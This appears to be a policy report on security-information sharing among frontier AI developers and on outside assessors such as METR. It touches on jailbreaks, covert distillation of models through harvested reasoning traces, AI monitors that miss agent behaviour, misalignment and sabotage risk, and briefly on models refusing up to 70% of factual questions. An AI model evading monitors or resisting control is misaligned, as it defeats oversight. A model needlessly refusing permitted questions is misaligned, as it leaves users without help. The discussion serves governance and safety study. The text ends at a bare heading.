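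Frontier developers also lack the pressures that give INPO its influence. An American nuclear plant cannot run without a licence, and its owners depend on an insurer that reads INPO's reports. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) drew lessons for AI from seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They judged that an industry-led certification scheme for AI developers would probably get only medium-low compliance, because firms would have little reason to join beyond their reputations. They rated a scheme backed by law best on compliance and security, but most burdensome for companies. They based these ratings on case studies and interviews, since nobody has yet run such a scheme for AI.

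Nuclear power and aviation mostly deal with accidents, whereas much AI security information concerns people trying to break in. A jailbreak is useful to anyone who hears of it and may be out of date within weeks, unlike a warning about a faulty valve, which is of little use to a saboteur and stays relevant for years. An evaluation every two years would therefore miss most of the important information about AI security. FS-ISAC's rapid warnings, with their limits on onward disclosure, are better suited to this kind of information than INPO's reviews, although they contain more about who is attacking than about why a bank's defences failed.

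National borders could also hinder sharing. INPO passes its main documents to a worldwide association of nuclear operators, but says that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced this in recent years. Frontier developers in the United States and China would face at least as many restrictions, and their governments may not want them to share at all.

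## How frontier AI developers share security information

Six American companies exchange some security information through a private agreement run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Developers also report flaws in other people's software to outside coordinators. In 2025, two developers tested each other's models and published the results.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to set up a channel for sharing security information since its launch in July 2023. In March 2025, its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the agreement. Over the previous year, the Forum had worked with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

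While it was preparing the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen. But both companies had chosen to publish this material, so the notifications are poor evidence that either would share information with its rivals that it preferred to keep private.

The agreement covers three categories of information.

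| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended function of a frontier model | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human direction |

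The agreement clearly covers jailbreaks and attempts to steal a model's weights. It is less clear that a developer would use it to explain why its own network defences failed, since the Forum defines vulnerabilities as flaws in models. The agreement mostly doesn't cover flaws in ordinary software, because it is meant for problems unique to frontier AI.

Information about capabilities is the most commercially sensitive category. A developer that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also reveals roughly how advanced the model is. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in 2023 only weakly supported notifying rivals before a launch. The Forum hasn't said whether its members share information about a capability before or after a launch.

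The Frontier Model Forum has published only an outline of what happens to a report. A member first decides whether to share anything, since the agreement is voluntary. The information must fit one of the three categories, and the Forum tries to get it to the teams that build the relevant defences at other companies. A May 2026 brief from the Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, finding and repairing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, planning for incidents and training models to resist known attacks. All nine concern safety or security, so a member may not use a rival's report simply to build a better product.

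That restriction would be hard to enforce. If a jailbreak report reveals how a rival trained its safeguards, the engineers who read it can't forget what they learned, and an outsider could hardly trace the report's influence on their next model. In its public descriptions, the Forum mentions no penalty for misuse, no deadline for passing on a flaw and no way to send a report anonymously.

### What the Forum has reported

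In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had "successfully shared" information in the categories the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said these had helped members make their models and systems safer. Members had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for handling dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

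The Frontier Model Forum gave no counts and named no flaw that a member had fixed because of a warning. In its May brief, it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" across the member companies, again without an example. It promised further updates over the coming months, but its *Publications* page listed none by September.

An outsider therefore can't tell how many reports the channel carries each year, whether all six companies contribute, how long they wait before warning the others, or how much of what they send was already public. The Forum's account is still some evidence that sharing happens, because it describes particular products, such as the test data, that members would have had trouble making without exchanging anything. However, those members fund the Forum, so its account isn't independent.

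Publishing a few totals would not help attackers. Anthropic already publishes how many flaws it has reported to software maintainers and how many it knows have been patched. The Forum could publish similar totals for jailbreaks, along with the typical delay between a member discovering one and warning about it. Figures for each company would be more sensitive, because a zero would embarrass that company, but outsiders would need them to spot a free-rider.

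Totals would be more informative if members agreed on which flaws are serious. The Frontier Model Forum has developed a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, with help from security experts at its member companies. Amazon welcomed the method, saying the industry previously had no agreed way to do this. With such a scale, recipients could deal with dangerous jailbreaks before trivial ones, and published totals could be broken down by severity.

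### Warnings about model copying

The public learned of the best-known use of the channel from the press. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, describes how outsiders do it covertly, often in breach of the teacher's terms of use. They may ask the teacher to solve large numbers of hard science problems and write out its reasoning, to correct a sample of reasoning, or to grade other answers and explain the grades. They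 then train their own model on the responses.

An honest customer could also send any of these requests, so one company may struggle to recognise copying from its own traffic alone. If it tells its rivals which networks of fake accounts it has closed, they can look for the same networks on their own services. An analyst quoted in O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* thought such coordination among American developers could help.

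The safety argument for stopping distillation is that the student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Forum director Meserole (2026) warned that hackers working for foreign governments could use the copied abilities against the United States. He added that if the copier released its model openly, criminals anywhere could use it with nothing to stop them.

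Developers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, which lets a competitor sell similar abilities without paying for the research behind them. Either motive would lead to the same exchange of warnings, so the exchange alone isn't evidence of which mattered more. According to Bloomberg, the companies were looking for distillation that violated their terms of service, and a customer can violate those terms without acquiring any dangerous ability. The Forum's list of what copiers want also includes general reasoning and image interpretation. The Forum argues that these could help attackers too, but the safety case is much stronger for skills useful in hacking or weapons research. Both motives were probably real, and the commercial one helps explain why competitors acted together.

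The scale of the copying is disputed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have described campaigns involving Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A White House memorandum in April said that the government also had information on "industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to share what it knew with American companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) favours sanctions against the copiers but acknowledges that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the affected companies, and that the public record doesn't show how much any Chinese developer depends on copying. A bill that a House committee approved in April would require the government to assess this and to set up a confidential channel for developers' reports.

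The three companies faced a common threat and had money at stake, but Just Security cites Bloomberg's finding that they shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed. In the economic models, firms conceal information when sharing it would hurt them and help a rival. Distillation warnings mostly avoid that problem because a developer that reports being copied admits little fault, and all three companies gain if the copying stops. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that developers would share information about an embarrassing breach.

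The warnings could also make outside scrutiny harder. An assessor who sends a model thousands of difficult questions and asks it to explain its answers may look like someone trying to copy it. If developers exchange lists of suspicious accounts, a mistake by one of them could get the assessor blocked by several. Assessors who rely on ordinary customer accounts would be most at risk. There is no public report of this happening.

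### The government's clearinghouse

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that dealt with both external scrutiny and information sharing. It invited developers to give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, so that officials could examine what the models can do. CGTN reported that the 30 days were a compromise between the 90 in an early draft and the 14 that companies wanted. The order also told agencies to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry to handle flaws in ordinary software, because AI models now find these flaws faster than people can fix them.

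The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are involved. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software checks the reports, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center receive the ranked reports and may contact the software's maker about a flaw. Gold Eagle is also supposed to keep different teams from searching the same code and to tell operators of critical infrastructure which patches to install first. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them.

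At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports, but gave no figures. The administration didn't name the participating AI companies, although Anthropic had said it would take part. A month later, security experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) were still unsure how much it would help. In September, Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) carried a federal notice urging public transit agencies to read about Gold Eagle, so officials were by then promoting it beyond the technology industry.

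Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports before they reached overworked maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she thought the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts. She also warned that a database of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers, who could break into one place instead of a thousand. She doubted that the Treasury should lead, because researchers and software makers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and already work with CISA, but have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in at all.

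Industry had already started similar projects. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell. Chainguard, a software security company, started Athena with partners that include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expects most people to keep reporting flaws first to the software's maintainers, and to turn to the government when they need national coordination.

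Frontier developers can use the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to report flaws that their models have found in other people's code. They give away little, since the flaws aren't their own. They may also value the clearinghouse's legal backing, although when it opened, the liability protections it relied on were due to expire at the end of September. Gold Eagle doesn't appear to be a channel for warning rivals about a jailbreak or admitting to a breach. Two days after the order, Meserole told Congress that improving existing channels would be faster than building new ones. He has a stake in this because he directs one of those channels, but the critics of Gold Eagle made much the same argument about CISA.

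### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's models. They published their findings that August. Each company acted as an outside assessor of its rival and also shared information with that rival by reporting what it found.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All of these models were already on sale, so either company could have bought access. Because they cooperated, both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the tests.

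Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. It judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models in most respects. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

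Much of this testing concerned how the models behave, for example whether they flatter users or scheme against them. Only the tests of jailbreaks and conflicting instructions bore directly on security, and neither company examined the other's networks, incident records or protection of model weights. Each company also chose tests it had developed while working on its own models, so the comparisons may have favoured the tester. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.

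At about the time of the cross-tests, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. This is a useful precedent for allowing outside scrutiny to continue during a commercial dispute. The cross-tests also show that rivals will publish unwelcome findings about each other, at least when the models are already public and both sides agree to it in advance. It is much less clear whether either company would let a competitor examine an unreleased model or a recent breach.

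### Who should be in the circle?

The Forum keeps its channel closed partly because it believes that members will stop contributing if they fear that a report could lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that companies had similarly stopped writing breach reports when plaintiffs might obtain them. A small group of security specialists who know one another can also act quickly, because the sender doesn't have to remove sensitive details or explain the basics.

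A larger group is more likely to leak. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking a serious jailbreak before everyone has fixed their models. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 11% with six members and about 33% with twenty. New members may also have weaker security than existing ones.

But secrecy doesn't protect developers outside the Forum, which include xAI, Mistral in France and every Chinese company. If a jailbreak also works on their models, attackers who discover it independently can keep using it there after the six members have fixed their own. The risk falls on the excluded companies' users and on the victims of any attack the jailbreak helps someone plan. Smaller developers may need the warnings most, because they have fewer people looking for flaws. The Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier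 developers.

The circle also lacks an outside check on honesty. Its six members can monitor one another, and Naghizadeh and Liu proved that three or more firms can in theory sustain sharing by reporting on each other's conduct. In practice, the others may never learn of a breach that one member conceals. Members may also all want to keep quiet about a problem that would embarrass them all, in which case monitoring one another wouldn't help the public.

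People and organisations outside the same six companies can also send and receive candid reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a government coordinator that would receive reports about dangerous AI abilities from developers and independent researchers. It would pass the important ones privately to whoever could act on them, such as another developer, a government agency or a company that rents out computing power. Outsiders could then contribute without getting access to everyone else's secrets. O'Brien's team found several obstacles, including existing definitions of dangerous capabilities that many of the experts they interviewed thought too vague. If the rules were unclear, companies might send too many reports to avoid blame, or withhold some for fear that legal protections wouldn't cover them.

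The Forum could also label its information by how widely it may be shared, as banks do when they colour-code warnings. A smaller developer could then learn which kind of attack to test for without receiving a working jailbreak. This would help the developer less than the full report, but it would also limit what could be leaked.

### Do assessors take part?

Assessors have no published role in the Forum's channel. If an assessor finds a jailbreak at one member, the other members will hear of it through the Forum only if that member shares it. The Forum's permitted uses of shared information include enabling "independent capability and safety evaluations", so some of what members learn may reach assessors indirectly, perhaps as better tests. The Forum has also said it wants to build channels to governments and other "relevant stakeholders", but it hasn't promised to include assessors.

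Assessors, like anyone else, can report software flaws to Gold Eagle, but doing so doesn't entitle them to see others' reports. In the cross-tests, the two developers did the assessing themselves.

There is no public evidence that developers have offered to share security information with one another as an alternative to outside audits. The Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025, a few months after its members signed the agreement, and Meserole told Congress that a wider range of organisations and methods should be used to evaluate models. An industry trying to replace audits with a private exchange would be less likely to do either. However, a company might propose that trade in a private meeting with officials, and documents like these would not record it.

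The Frontier Model Forum has come closer to offering sharing in place of mandatory incident reports, because it prefers voluntary channels for near misses. In slides for a government workshop in May 2026, it noted that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". If legislators left near misses to voluntary channels, regulators would depend on developers' goodwill to hear about these less serious incidents. An assessor with access to a developer's internal records could still find them if the developer had recorded them.

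## How assessors examine frontier AI developers

An outsider with a customer account can find a jailbreak, but an assessor has to see inside the company to learn how it handles its own breaches. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed sorting audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor may see and how much it must take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

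| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system, tested from outside, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Some inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems in whatever it did not sample, long-running concealment |
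| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Every model, internal messages about safety and security, any process it asks about | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, computing hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss fraud. Brundage's group recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The group thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment in the necessary tools began soon.

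### What other developers could learn at each level

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor tests several versions of a model, reads its reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A thief who got the auditor's notes could find working jailbreaks in them, and the model's reasoning would help anyone trying to copy the model by distillation. Other developers could try the jailbreaks on their own models, but they would learn little about how the company protects its network or model weights, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word for this. That is a serious gap, since a company can guard its public product well and leave its training systems exposed. Thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier developers,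 according to Brundage and colleagues.

An AAL-2 auditor re-runs some of the company's tests, reads records of past incidents and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. The auditor might conclude that the company followed its release rules for a particular model. A leak from an AAL-2 audit could hurt the developer directly by showing an intruder which defences have failed and may still fail. But other developers could also learn from the audit why a safeguard failed, which companies that fear lawsuits often avoid writing down.

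AAL-2 is also the lowest level at which an auditor could compare a developer's incident records with what it has told the Frontier Model Forum. This comparison would probably miss a breach that the developer never recorded, because auditors at this level assume the developer isn't actively deceiving them.

An AAL-3 auditor with continuous access to internal messages could learn of an incident early enough for a warning to help other companies. It could also conclude that it had not missed any large training run. But a leak might expose anything the company has, including model weights, and the many subcontractors involved would add to the risk. Staff who know that an auditor can read their messages may also write less, so I expect the chilling effect to be stronger than in a short audit of one system.

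Brundage and colleagues would bar the audited company from paying AAL-3 auditors and send the unredacted reports to an oversight body. If one body received the reports on several developers, it could notice a weakness common to two of them without any auditor breaching confidentiality.

AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control. Auditors would inspect sites at short notice, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and reward whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. One purpose would be to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. A leak from such an audit could reveal the layout of sensitive data centres and how to fool the inspectors. Other developers would mainly learn whether a rival was keeping to an agreement, and less about flaws they could fix in their own systems.

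Findings from shallow audits are probably the easiest to share with other developers. A tester can describe a jailbreak without revealing anything about the company that built the model, but explaining how an intruder got past a company's defences also reveals what those defences are. Auditors with more access learn more that other developers could use, but they can safely share a smaller proportion of it.

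### What the safeguards cost

Hackers also target assessors. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, disclosed two near misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used it to spend a large amount of METR's credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached anything sensitive.

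To limit this risk, a developer can have auditors read its most sensitive documents on site or on laptops that it issues and monitors. This makes bulk theft harder, but an auditor who can't take copies has to rely on memory to notice that two companies have made the same mistake. Monitoring the laptops may also show the developer what the auditor is investigating, whereas Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't observe.

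Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An assessor could likewise keep staff who know one developer's secrets away from its work on another, but then nobody would be able to notice that both developers had made the same mistake. Separate teams working on a single audit can also miss problems, because a model and a network that each look safe can be unsafe together.

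Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a chip, would be less of an obstacle to shared learning. An auditor can use them to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer, then put the same questions to the next company's model and compare the results. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in a trial of this approach, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Auditors also can't use an enclave to find out why nobody noticed an intruder for a month.

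Redacted reports are the most common compromise. Other developers usually get only the public version, so they miss details that their security teams could handle responsibly. A separate version for those teams, with limits on further sharing like those banks put on their warnings, would restore some of those details.

A company can avoid most of these leaks by relying on its own internal auditors, who report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reduces the security risk but raises more doubts about independence. Internal auditors also see only one company, so they can't carry lessons between developers. Outside assessors weren't well placed to do so either in 2025, when the paper found that they mostly tested specific abilities and safeguards of individual models and saw little evidence of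 checks on how companies were run. The paper also cites 2024 figures that put major releases about 110 days apart, so a developer may replace a model soon after a long audit of it ends.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, is unlikely. A detailed appendix describes how the company monitors models used by its own staff, for example by having software check records of the models' work afterwards. METR read the internal version, which was redacted for public release.

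METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from the models it had in July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

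Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The public learned METR's conclusion about the monitoring but did not see the examples behind it. Anthropic's willingness to allow criticism to be published counts in its favour, though one published review doesn't show how a developer would use a veto on a more critical one.

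METR's review was light and relied only on the internal report. METR did no testing of its own, so in that respect the review fell short of even an AAL-1 audit. Still, the evidence of weak monitoring came from Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to make its own monitoring look worse than it was. The greater risk is that Anthropic knew of other failures and left them out of both versions of the report, or that it never noticed them.

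Other developers could have used the withheld examples. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn of the assessor Apollo Research report that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main way these companies oversee their internal AI agents. If one company's monitor misses a kind of behaviour, a rival's may well miss it too, which the rival could check in an afternoon by running the same examples. Assessors could have added the examples to their standard tests. Customers and regulators would have needed much less detail to decide how far to trust Anthropic's assurances.

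Publication would also have had risks. A disloyal employee, or an intruder using Anthropic's internal agents, could have learned which actions the monitor was likely to miss. The examples might also have ended up in training data for future models and taught them how to avoid detection. Anthropic could have reduced the danger from people by waiting to publish until it had fixed the monitor, as people who find software flaws do. A delay would have done less to reduce the danger from future models, particularly if the weakness was hard to fix.

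Anthropic could have shared the examples with other developers without publishing them, by sending them to the people who run monitors at the other five companies in the Frontier Model Forum. It is unclear whether it did, or whether the Forum's agreement covers a weak monitor, which is part of the system around a model.

METR had also seen unredacted material that spring, when Anthropic gave it the full text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a synopsis of what Anthropic planned to redact from the public version. An assessor's synopsis can help readers judge whether redactions are hiding bad news, but a rival's security team would need the redacted details.

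### When rivals are the reason for redacting

Anthropic withheld far more in November. From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and the use of AI. The study was closer to an AAL-2 audit in length and access than the October review was, although it dealt with a single question. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

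Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to give its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

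Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It had a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one, because a description of how one company sped up its research could help other companies do the same. But rivals could have used the evidence about weak monitoring to make their own systems safer, and would have gained little commercially from it. In both METR reviews, Anthropic's right to redact was broad enough to cover either kind of information. A narrower rule could protect research methods while letting security lessons reach other developers, but someone would have to decide how to treat information that fell into both categories.

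The public version of the risk report was less specific than the private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

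The numbers barely differ, but they bear on whether Anthropic had reached a warning threshold it had set for itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed that threshold, while agreeing that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic was more open with its assessor than with the public, as defenders of confidential review in the nuclear industry would expect. But it had volunteered for the review, and a less willing company might have been guarded with both the assessor and the public.

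### The terms for resident assessors

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather have outsiders read the material and report their conclusions.

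*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. Anthropic kept a right to require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), each working within an agreed scope. Apollo's method is to test a developer's safety claims one at a time. Its proposed claims about monitoring include that monitors cover every internal use of AI agents and that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. If several developers let assessors test the same claims, the results would be much easier to compare than reports written to each company's own outline.

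| Assessment | Can the developer redact? | Can it delay publication? | Can it veto publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes, any part | Unclear | Yes |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research | Yes, anything non-public | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR's resident team at Anthropic | Yes, but narrowly | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Yes, confidential information | It can request a delay | No, they publish independently |

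The November assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain why its redaction right was so broad. Later reports will be a better test of how narrow the redactions are. OpenAI's right to request delays could matter a great deal for findings about jailbreaks, depending largely on whether an assessor can refuse.

It is unclear whether any of these assessors may privately warn another developer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that embedded evaluators should, among other things, "report incidents", but he did not specify in that passage who would receive the reports. A right to publish only partly substitutes for a right to warn, because the developer can redact the useful details before publication, and another company may need a finding that is too dangerous to publish.

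METR, for example, works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose its staff at Anthropic discovered a way to disable a monitor that would probably also work at OpenAI. They could ask Anthropic to warn OpenAI, or they could suggest that METR's staff at OpenAI run a particular test, without saying why. With the second option, OpenAI would find the flaw in its own system without anyone telling it about Anthropic's. But METR would be using one client's secret to benefit another, which a strict confidentiality agreement or a clean-team rule could forbid. Developers could agree in advance on which kinds of flaw an assessor may pass on, to whom, and how soon.

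### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The White House has since added deadlines. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

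Companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone knows the minimum standards. This may do little harm if the first audits take longer than a month, but an auditor suited to an undemanding scope may not suit the eventual standards. It is also unclear who will be able to redact, delay or veto the auditors' reports, and whether an auditor may warn another signatory. The standards would be a good place to settle both questions, because if all six companies followed the same rule, none would have to worry that it was giving away more than its rivals.

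In August, officials showed some developers a government framework for evaluating AI models but did not publish it. Developers who haven't seen it can't prepare for it or learn from it, and independent assessors can't say what a good result means. Keeping test questions secret can be sensible, because they lose their value once a company can train a model to answer them, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. But developers are best placed to train a model for the test, and some of them have seen the framework. Officials could publish the topics and scoring method and keep the questions secret from everyone, including developers.

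### Findings pooled across developers

At least one assessor has published findings drawn from several developers' confidential information. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of misalignment in AI agents the companies use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* with few important redactions. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR left out nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

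This pilot is the best evidence so far that an assessor can pass lessons from one frontier developer to another. All four companies agreed to take part, and any other developer could read the result. Perhaps they redacted less than Anthropic did in November because the subject was less useful to competitors, or because no company wanted to delay a joint report. We can't tell which explanation is right from one pilot.

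With only four companies in a pooled report, readers could probably tell which one had suffered a serious lapse, and that company might be reluctant to join the next exercise. Pooled reports are therefore better suited to problems that most developers share than to a single embarrassing breach.

Government assessors can also pool results. In December, the UK's AISI drew on its tests of unreleased models to warn, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

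### Are the assessors independent, and are there enough of them?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a serious check on Anthropic, arguing that it isn't independent, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

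Gyges wrote in September, before the October terms resolved part of the criticism by removing the veto. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and METR's October review was unflattering. But the objection about power still stands, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The accord that commits Anthropic to having some outside auditor is also voluntary. Stricter independence rules could have a drawback too, since social ties may make people at different companies more willing to speak frankly to METR, and losing some of that candour would make its assessments less useful.

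In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) values outside evaluators but worries that nobody yet knows what they should check, as there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself published so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Publication would also make the evidence available to every developer, which private audits don't ensure. Anthropic replies that some evidence would help attackers or competitors. This objection is sound for working attack methods and research secrets, but weaker for a general description of what a monitor failed to detect.

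Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her company is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so it has an interest in the matter. Repeatable tests would also help developers share security information, because a second developer can run them without learning anything about the first.

The shortage of assessors may be harder to fix than their lack of independence. METR's eleven-week assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, to answer one question about one company. Repeating it simultaneously at all six companies that must hire auditors by the end of December would take about fifteen full-time people. Placing six resident staff at each company would take 36, not counting anyone needed to examine network security, weapons risks or management. Using the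 same few assessors everywhere would ease the shortage and help them notice common problems, but their mistakes would also be repeated across companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models got into real companies' systems, all during tests built by a single evaluation partner.

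## Contracts and laws on passing security information on

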